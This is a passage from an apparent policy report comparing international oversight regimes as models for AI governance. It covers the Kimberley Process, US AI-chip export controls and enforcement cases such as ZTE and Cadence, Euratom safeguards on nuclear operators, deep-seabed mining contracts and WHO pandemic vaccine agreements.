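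Trade data support the claim that more stones now go through official channels. Sierra Leone's recorded diamond exports rose from about $26 million in 2001 to about $142 million in 2005. Peace allowed more mining, which explains some of the increase, but dealers also had a new reason to export legally because stones without a certificate had become harder to sell. Legal exports gave a poor government more tax revenue and a better idea of who was trading.

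The same data can expose fraud that is large compared with a country's own output, as in Congo, but they are much less useful for detecting fraud on a smaller scale. If a country that mines a million carats a year exported another 50,000 smuggled carats, the extra 5% could easily pass as an error in the production estimate.

World totals are even less helpful, because an analyst can't find illicit diamonds by subtracting world production from world trade. Russia produced 31.5 million carats in 2025, about 32% of world output, which implies a world total of about 98 million. Yet India alone imported about 106 million carats that year, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). The gap need not come from smuggling, since dealers also sell stones from old stocks and the same stone can enter a country more than once.

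On the evidence, the scheme has made the trade easier to monitor and can detect gross fraud, but the fall in conflict diamonds does little to show that it stopped wars. Consumers may also assume that a certificate covers more than it does. IMPACT withdrew in December 2017, arguing that the scheme gave buyers false confidence. Other campaign groups have stayed as observers, so they still attend meetings and serve on review teams.

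### Russian diamonds and G7 tracing

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the problem of government violence on a much larger scale. Russia is the world's largest diamond producer. Its output in 2025 was worth $2.72 billion, about 30% of the world total, according to EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026). The state controls Alrosa, the country's main producer. Russian diamonds still receive Kimberley certificates because they do not meet the definition of conflict diamonds.

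The G7 countries acted outside the Kimberley Process when they banned direct imports of Russian diamonds from the start of 2024. From March they extended the ban to larger Russian stones cut in other countries, and this extension now covers stones above half a carat.

The second ban matters more because cutters in India process over 90% of the world's diamonds. Under ordinary customs rules, a Russian stone becomes an Indian product once an Indian company cuts it. A Kimberley certificate doesn't help a customs officer in New York identify the stone as Russian, since it covers a whole shipment of rough stones, may omit the countries of origin and does not stay with a stone after cutting.

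The G7 planned a tracing system separate from the Kimberley Process. Officials in Antwerp would check the origin of rough stones and issue a G7 certificate, and digital records would link each polished stone to the rough it came from. Traders complained about delays and costs, and African producers objected to sending their stones through Belgium. The EU postponed compulsory tracing more than once.

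G7 tracing is more demanding than the Kimberley scheme because it tracks individual stones rather than shipments. It also doesn't need Russia's agreement. But it applies only to G7 markets, and Russian stones with valid Kimberley certificates can still be sold elsewhere.

### The deadlock over the definition

The participants decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to the core document. A government that the new definition might cover can therefore veto it. By contrast, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote.

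Governments have tried for years to widen the definition. Rapaport, a diamond trade publication, reported that one attempt to include human rights abuses and systemic violence failed because participants were not unanimous. At the same meeting, however, they endorsed the WDC's updated warranties, in which traders promise to respect human rights.

In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording for the definition of conflict diamonds. The World Diamond Council (WDC) said the proposal had broad support, but the annual meeting in Dubai that November ended without agreement. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that, according to campaign groups, vetoes came from all sides, so Russia was not the only obstacle.

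The participants met again in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The WDC's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, told the opening session, "We need a decision on two words," but the participants did not reach one. The campaign groups said the participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds help finance Russia's war.

The meeting adopted four administrative decisions. Two concerned money for the secretariat, one covered what happens when there is no vice-chair, and the fourth chose Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. By then, participants had submitted 54 annual reports for 2025, and the monitoring group had finished six reports on review visits. VanderLinden said the WDC would ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take up the definition.

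## Export licences and company compliance programmes

Like a Kimberley certificate, an export licence for sensitive technology shows that a government has approved a shipment, but the government must also judge who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the goods. Exporters do much of the investigating because they know their customers better than officials do. Many controlled goods, including machine tools, chemicals and the chips used to train AI models, are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

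### Supplier groups, the Security Council and national law

Governments coordinate their export controls through four main supplier groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and most other dual-use technology. It began in 1996 and has 42 participating states, which do not include China.

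Wassenaar members agree on lists of goods to control, and each member then decides which exports to allow. The lists are not legally binding. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that members decide by consensus and that critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the lists. Several members, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, have since added items such as quantum computers to their national lists without waiting for consensus.

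UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member. It followed the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had ordered centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme from a private factory in Malaysia. The resolution requires every state to maintain effective export controls on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, and to penalise violations. A Security Council committee reviews states' reports but has no inspectors. The resolution does not specifically require states to control AI chips.

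Only national or EU law binds the exporter. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for dual-use goods, and anyone who wilfully breaks its rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 sets a common control list, while member states issue the licences and punish offenders. Both systems also have catch-all rules, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if, for example, the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for a nuclear weapon. Like the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons, these rules cover items that the lists have missed.

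American controls also apply to goods after they leave the United States. A Malaysian company may need a BIS licence to resell an American chip to a third country. The same can apply to a chip made in Taiwan if its maker used American technology. This matters a great deal for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading chips.

### One licence application

Suppose an American firm wants to sell 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Malaysian company that rents out computing power.

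1. **Classification.** The firm finds the chip's place on the control list. BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category of chip starts at 4,800.
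2. **End user.** The firm checks the buyer and its owners against government lists, including the Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. It must also find out where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
3. **End use.** The firm asks what the chips will do and who will rent them, and may ask the buyer to certify its answers. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* lists warning signs that BIS published in May 2025, such as an unknown installation address or a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips.
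4. **Review.** The firm applies to BIS online. The departments of Defense, State and Energy can also examine the application and object to it. The agencies are supposed to settle it within 90 days or refer it to the president.
5. **Conditions.** A licence may forbid resale, restrict who can use the chips or require delivery reports. The exporter has to pass on to the buyer the conditions that apply to it.
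6. **Records.** The firm keeps its contracts, invoices and correspondence for five years, and BIS can demand to see them.

The weakest evidence in this process is about what the buyer will do later. A buyer can describe its plans honestly and then change them, or rent the chips to someone it did not mention, so governments sometimes send someone to check.

### Why a check abroad needs consent

American officials can visit the buyer before BIS decides on a licence, or after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be. BIS posts export control officers at some embassies for this work. In the Malaysian example, an officer might compare the serial numbers on the racks with those on the invoice.

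The officer has no legal right to enter. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. The Malaysian company can agree to a visit in its contract, but it cannot give permission on behalf of Malaysia. OPCW inspectors have a stronger position, because the host state accepted their visits when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

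China's Ministry of Commerce arranges American checks in China under an understanding that the two governments reached in 2004. By 2022 many requests had gone unanswered, and in October that year the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set deadlines. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can place the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. If the government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List.

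In December 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 25 Chinese companies off its Unverified List after China's commerce ministry allowed checks to go ahead. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow still prevented checks. The threat of losing supplies gained US inspectors some access in China but none in Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions and had much less American trade left to lose.

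### What a compliance programme contains

A large exporter may handle thousands of orders a week, far more than officials could examine. It therefore needs an internal compliance programme, which is the company's own system for following export-control law. The European Commission's 2019 guidance describes seven parts:

- a commitment from senior management
- clear responsibilities and enough staff
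- training
- screening of products, customers and end uses
- audits, with a way to report and correct mistakes
- record keeping
- physical and computer security.

Most of the daily compliance work is screening. Software compares each order with the government lists and holds any possible match until a specialist clears it. The specialist needs the authority to stop a sale, so the guidance recommends that they be independent of the sales department.

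Most exporters in the United States and the EU can choose whether to have a compliance programme, and a good one can reduce the penalty for a violation. Under Article 12 of Regulation 2021/821, however, a company that uses an EU global licence must have a programme unless the national authority considers it unnecessary. A global licence lets one exporter send a type of product to several buyers or countries without applying each time. The company spends money on compliance but can sell faster, while officials have fewer applications to read and can check the company's compliance system instead.

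A compliance programme that looks complete on paper can still fail, because the people who run it work for a company that profits from the sales they review. Officials need to test the programme from time to time, and the company must face penalties if it fails.

### Validated End-Users

The American Validated End-User programme, which began in 2007, offers foreign buyers a similar bargain. A committee of US agencies examines a factory's business, customers and compliance system. If the committee approves, suppliers can send the factory specified goods without individual licences. In return, the factory keeps records and agrees to on-site reviews by American officials.

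China was the first country the programme covered. The Chinese companies had agreed to reviews of their sites, but in 2008 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had approved the sites before reaching a specific agreement with Beijing on reviewing them.

The main beneficiaries later included the Chinese plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, which relied on American chipmaking tools. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end their status on 31 December. It then gave both companies annual licences for 2026, which allowed their supplies to continue but on less secure terms.

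BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. An operator could receive AI chips without a licence for each shipment if it disclosed its ownership and customers, met security standards and accepted on-site reviews. In January 2025 the agency split the authorisation in two, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could seek a universal authorisation to build data centres worldwide. Companies from many more countries could seek a national authorisation, but not those from China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

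The revised scheme was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last week. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, some of the baseline security obligations were not due to apply until January 2026. By then the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule. The scheme would have been the closest existing model for inspecting AI data centres abroad, but it left almost no experience to learn from.

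### ZTE and Cadence

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, bought American components and sold products containing them to Iran and North Korea without the licences it needed. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and accept penalties of $1.19 billion, of which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended $300 million. ZTE also agreed to a court-appointed monitor for three years and a suspended seven-year ban on receiving American exports.

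In April 2018 BIS imposed the ban. ZTE had told the agency that it had punished 35 employees for their part in the scheme, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. The company depended on American chips and software, and it stopped its main operations within a month.

Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It replaced its board and senior managers, and had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators, chosen by BIS and answerable to it, to work inside the company for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July but can reimpose it during those ten years.

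The United States put its own monitors inside ZTE, a major Chinese company, which no arms control treaty had done. This was possible because ZTE depended on American parts, and a company with other suppliers could have refused. The case also shows how much enforcement can depend on politics. President Trump had said publicly in May that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business.

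Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. Between 2015 and 2021, it and its Chinese subsidiary supplied about $45 million of products to China's National University of Defense Technology without licences, on at least 56 occasions. The university was on the Entity List because of its work on supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons research. The orders came under another name, Central South CAD Center. Some employees in China knew who the customer was, and one asked colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

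In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty, accept three years of probation and pay more than $140 million, about three times the value of the sales and about 3% of its 2024 revenue. The agreement came four years after the last sales and ten years after the first. Cadence had a compliance programme throughout, but screening software cannot match a false name with a listed one, and it is of little use when the staff who know the truth hide it.

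### AI chip rules in late 2026

American controls on AI chips have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exports of the most powerful AI chips to China need a licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule adds worldwide licensing and a control on some AI model weights |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
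| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider some sales to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS controls chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, and removes most of the Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 change, described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), applies to chips that were already on sale in the United States and fall below new performance limits. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not. According to Finnegan, another law firm, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, that shipments to China and Macau stay within a 50% cap, and that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips. The exporter must also know its customers and prevent diversion.

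Chinese companies could also use such chips outside China. In May 2026, BIS told exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the company is (Quartz, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that this requirement is older than the Diffusion Rule, so it survived the decision not to enforce that rule.

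Renting computing power was a bigger gap. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

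Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US export rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million.

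The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. Running for three months at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta used about 16 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. So the rule covers clusters much smaller than a frontier AI developer needs. BIS also adds together data centres that operate as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by giving Chinese customers 500 chips at each of two linked sites.

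The duty continues after delivery. If the Malaysian company in the earlier example rents its 2,000 chips to local banks and later moves 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the change of use needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it sees a risk of diversion there. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the transactions. Far fewer controls remain on AI models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced closed models, but the November rule removed that control.

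As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires chipmakers to verify where their chips are, but the Chip Security Act would. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would allow verification through facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

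The bill is one of three chip measures that may go into the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The third would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described them as still under consideration that day.

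### Objections to export controls as a model

These controls serve one country's policy. Malaysia had no vote on the November rule, although it affects data centres in Malaysia, and China is its main target. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the three bills in July. The licence conditions protect American customers' supply and the American lead in AI. They don't require the developer using the chips to test its models or have safeguards. An American company can buy the same chips at home without a licence, so the controls don't limit most of the leading developers.

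This is a strong objection to treating export controls as international oversight, but a weaker one to using their methods, which can serve shared rules as well as national ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention already relies on national licensing and end-use certificates for trade in some scheduled chemicals. States that agreed on safety conditions for large data centres could likewise write them into licences, and the companies would already have staff who know how to apply licence conditions.

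Smuggling is a more practical problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with about 140,000 as its central figure. The wide range shows how little is known about the scale of smuggling. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Officials may also fail to follow up a case. House Democrats are seeking records on how the government handled an investigation in Singapore into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

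The controls would still be useful even if 140,000 chips were smuggled, because smuggled chips cost more, come without the maker's support and are harder to assemble into one large cluster. But a treaty body that relied on export records to count a country's chips could undercount them by enough to miss a frontier training run.

The rules also change between administrations, and sometimes within one. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in 2025, relaxed controls on sales to China in January 2026 and tightened controls on data centres that November. Being able to change rules quickly has some value in such a fast-moving field. BIS put the November rule into force while it was still inviting comments, far faster than states can change the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

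The speed with which BIS can change its rules creates uncertainty for companies. A data centre operator that relied on the government's earlier view of cloud computing may have signed long contracts with Chinese customers, and must now seek a licence for them. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule also makes "contestable assertions" about whether some past arrangements were legal. Foreign governments face the same uncertainty. Before opening their data centres to American reviewers in return for chips, they would want assurance that the next administration would keep the bargain, and a regulation that BIS can rewrite by itself cannot provide it.

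## Companies answerable directly to an international body

American export controls give one government power over foreign companies, but in a few industries states have given an international body some direct power over companies. These companies report to the body, pay it or can lose something valuable if it decides against them. Nuclear operators in the European Union (EU) come closest to being regulated by an international body the way firms are regulated by their own governments.

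### Nuclear operators and the European Commission

Six states founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, by treaty in 1957. Its members today are the EU states, and the European Commission acts for it. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes the Commission responsible for safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use.

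The Euratom Treaty puts duties directly on operators. Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Under Article 79, operators must keep records that account for their nuclear material and produce them on request. They tell their own government what they have sent to the Commission, but the information doesn't go through a national authority first, as declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention do.

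Article 81 gives the Commission's inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and people, as far as safeguards require. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in its country, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. National officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. If a company refuses entry, the Commission asks for an order from the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. In an urgent case, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

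Article 83 lists four sanctions that the Commission can impose on a company, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. a warning
2. withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
3. up to four months under an outside administrator or board, chosen jointly by the Commission and the company's government
4. withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The last sanction could close a fuel factory, which has to stop work without uranium. The treaty gives the Community legal ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium and gives operators the right to use them, which makes this sanction easier to justify. The list of sanctions does not include fines. For breaches of other parts of the treaty, the Commission can only call on the company's government to have the company punished.

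Safeguards don't cover material that a state is processing for defence or keeping at a military site. This exemption matters most in France, the only member with nuclear weapons.

### The uranium that left Lingen by mistake

Advanced Nuclear Fuels made reactor fuel at Lingen, Germany. It received uranium from its parent company in Richland, Washington, and sent back the empty containers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how one of these return shipments went wrong.

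On 8 May 1990, workers moved a pallet with two containers to take out one box of uranium pellets. Someone then left the pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, with three boxes still in it holding about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material. Three days later, another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry with 72 empty containers. The man in charge noticed the radioactivity labels, assumed the containers were empty and replaced the labels with ones marking them as empty.

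The uranium flew from Luxembourg to Seattle as ordinary cargo and reached Richland on 15 May, where a routine radiation check revealed it. The seals showed that nobody had taken anything out. The Lingen plant did not notice the boxes were missing until Richland told it, and it informed the Commission the next day.

The Commission accepted that this was negligence and that nobody had meant to divert anything. But the company had exported nuclear material without advance notice, and its records were wrong. Euratom measures enriched uranium in effective kilograms, calculated by multiplying the weight by the square of the enrichment. The general rule required notice only for exports above one effective kilogram, and this shipment was less than 0.2. The company had still broken its obligations, because in 1985 the Commission had set rules for the Lingen plant that required notice of smaller exports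 too.

The Commission put the company under administration from 21 August to 21 December, but only for matters connected with safeguards. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers or staff. Their job was to check the company's internal rules, change them if necessary and supervise how staff applied them. Germany agreed to the appointments in a letter of 15 August (European Commission, 1990).

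The company challenged the sanction in October. Under Article 83, an appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), the company argued that it had already tightened its procedures, for example by checking containers for radiation before loading them, and that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors. Since 1979 it had received more than 350 consignments without making such an error when it returned the containers. But it did not oppose letting the administrators finish. On 7 December, two months after the appeal and two weeks before the administrators' term ended, the Court ordered immediate enforcement. A less cooperative company might have kept the administrators out for half of their four-month term.

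The full case ended in January 1993, when the Court of Justice rejected the company's challenge in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (1993). The company had argued mainly that the Commission could punish only a breach that was still going on, and that the sanction was disproportionate.

Outside administration was a harsh response to a mistake that the company had itself reported. The limited sanctions available under Article 83 may partly explain it. The Commission thought a warning too mild and could not impose a fine, so it chose a sanction that national regulators would normally reserve for much worse conduct.

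Later published cases were milder. In 2006 the Commission warned the operator of Sellafield, a British nuclear site, about its accounting, but did not find that any material had been lost or diverted (European Commission, 2006). It repealed that decision in August 2009 (European Commission, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r*, 2010, the Polish version of the summary). It also warned a Portuguese research centre for late and incomplete declarations and unreliable accounts, and gave it three months to report on how it had corrected them (European Commission, *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802*, 2021).

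The Commission has authority over a company only while the company's state is a member of Euratom, so it lost its authority over Sellafield when the United Kingdom left in 2020.

### What an operator reports today

New safeguards rules took effect on 6 July 2025. The European Commission (2025) says they reduce the burden on users of small amounts of material and bring inspectors' needs into the design of complex plants from the start.

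*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires a company planning a new nuclear fuel factory to send the European Commission a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The Commission then consults the company and its government and issues a decision, addressed to the company, that sets rules for that factory, such as where to measure material and how often to take stock.

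Once the factory holds material, it must report every change in its stock within 15 days of the end of each month. It must also tell the Commission its plans for the coming year by 15 November, and give at least 40 days' notice of the programme for a stocktake. Some of the reporting forms will change, but according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, operators use the old ones until 16 October 2028.

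An operator therefore deals continuously with the Commission, while a chemical firm may see international inspectors once in several years. The Commission can also adapt its requirements to a single site without a new treaty or regulation.

### Contracts to explore the deep seabed

Euratom's members already share courts and much other law. The International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, has members from every part of the world and relies on contracts. It manages the minerals of "the Area", the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea's term for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Most of the commercial interest is in nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

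Under the Convention, a private company may explore the Area only if it has a contract with the Authority and a sponsoring state that vouches for and supervises it. An exploration contract for nodules gives the company the sole right to explore its site for them for 15 years, and can be extended. In return, the company must report every year, collect environmental data and let the Authority's inspectors board its ships. Many applicants have also had to propose an area big enough for two mines, half of which the Authority keeps for developing countries or its own future mining enterprise.

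The International Seabed Authority can fine a company in proportion to its breach of contract. It can suspend or end the contract only if the company ignores warnings and commits serious, persistent and wilful violations, or disobeys a final ruling. Except in an emergency, it must give the company a fair chance to use the courts before enforcing any of these penalties. Disputes go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), where a company can sue the Authority in its own name.

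The Authority has not yet adopted rules for commercial mining. Its 2026 session ended without agreement on them, as dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported.

### What a sponsoring state must do

A company that wants to mine the deep seabed usually gets a state to sponsor it by setting up a subsidiary in that state. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which belongs to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In 2010 Nauru told the International Seabed Authority that it could not afford to pay for a serious accident, and asked what a sponsor would be liable for. The Authority's Council referred the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber at ITLOS, the law of the sea tribunal.

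The eleven judges of the Seabed Disputes Chamber gave a unanimous advisory opinion in February 2011. It was the Chamber's first decision (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17*, 2011) and the first use of the Tribunal's power to give advisory opinions (Freestone, *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, 2011).

In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber held that a sponsoring state has a duty of due diligence, which means it must do its best to make the company comply but does not guarantee that it will. The state must pass laws, supervise the company and enforce the rules, and it must take more care with riskier activities. A private agreement with the company is not enough. Regardless of what the company does, the state must also take a precautionary approach, apply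 the best environmental practices and make sure that the company assesses its environmental impact.

Suppose NORI's machines stirred up sediment that ruined another company's site. Nauru would be liable if it had neglected its duties and this had caused the damage. If it had adequate laws and had enforced them, it would owe nothing, even if NORI could not pay for all the damage. The judges recognised that some victims might therefore get no compensation and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. Under the Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, the launching state pays for damage on the ground however careful it was.

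The judges also held that rich and poor sponsoring states have the same general duties. Otherwise companies might register in whichever state supervised them least, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. The principle is sound, but Nauru would have to supervise work thousands of kilometres away by a company with far more technical staff than Nauru has specialists. An AI developer could also look for a lenient sponsoring state.

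### The Metals Company turns to Washington

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would ask the United States, which has never joined the Convention, for permission to mine. An American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to mine in international waters. In April President Trump signed an order to speed up such permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. The application included seabed that NORI was exploring under its contract with the Authority.

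The Authority's Council asked its technical commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations, and insisted on a fair procedure. NORI's contract was due to expire in July 2026. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported that NORI sued the Authority in June to stop it from cancelling the contract, alleging a breach of due process. A sister company sponsored by Tonga brought a parallel case.

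These were the first contested cases to reach the Chamber. Its orders of 18 July gave the first judicial guidance on how the Authority should use its discretion while the cases are pending (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026). The Council extended the disputed exploration deal that month (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*), and the company could continue exploring (Fenstad, *Omstridt selskap får fortsette leting etter havbunnsmineraler*, 2026).

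Meanwhile, in August, NOAA published the American application, which covers both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying the exploration application without first releasing the documents behind it. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says this was the first such certification since Trump took office.

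The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA's decision on its seabed mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies are also applying, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which had cleared an early stage of the American process by June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

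The company has kept its international contract while seeking a licence from a state outside the regime. The Authority's main threat was to revoke a company's exclusive right to a site, and that threat is much weaker if another government will grant a right to the same site.

The Authority's members still have some leverage. The Convention forbids them to recognise mineral rights that anyone acquires outside it, and The Metals Company depends on firms in member states, such as Allseas, which owns its mining ship and is based in Switzerland. But those governments may not be willing to act against their own companies.

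The United States would also keep some duties. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary international law obliges even a state outside the Convention to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects before mining starts. On this view, leaving out the Authority puts more of the responsibility on the licensing state. Other states would then have a claim against the United States, but there would still be no inspector on the ship.

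### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) has no power to license vaccine makers, but it coordinates a network of laboratories that collect flu viruses from around the world. Manufacturers need these viruses to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its samples of H5N1 bird flu, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

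The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, responded in May 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The Framework is not a treaty. It contains a standard contract, though, and a manufacturer that wants flu viruses with pandemic potential from the network has to sign one with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it
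- reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant such licences free of royalties.

If a company chose the first two options and made five million doses a week in a pandemic, it would give WHO 500,000 of them each week and offer another 500,000 at a reduced price. It would owe these doses as it made them, so WHO would not have to wait for richer customers to receive theirs first.

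Companies that use the network also pay WHO an annual contribution. The total was set at half the network's running costs, or $28 million a year, and most of it goes toward preparing poorer countries for a pandemic.

The timing of these agreements helps WHO. A company signs when the virus samples are useful and a pandemic is only a possibility, so it gives up little at the time by promising a tenth of its future output. WHO could hardly get such terms during a pandemic, when governments would be bidding for every dose.

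But no flu pandemic has yet tested the contracts, and they have weaknesses. They cover physical samples, but a company can now make some vaccines from a virus's published genetic sequence without receiving a sample. Disputes go to binding arbitration only on conditions that both sides accept. A government can also stop doses from leaving the country, whatever the manufacturer has promised. India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, when its own epidemic worsened, which cut supplies to the international COVAX programme.

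### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange beyond flu. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO and, in a pandemic emergency, aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to it as they produce them. They would donate at least 10% of production and sell the rest of the 20% to WHO at affordable prices. The system would cover genetic sequences as well as samples, which would close the largest gap in the flu contracts.

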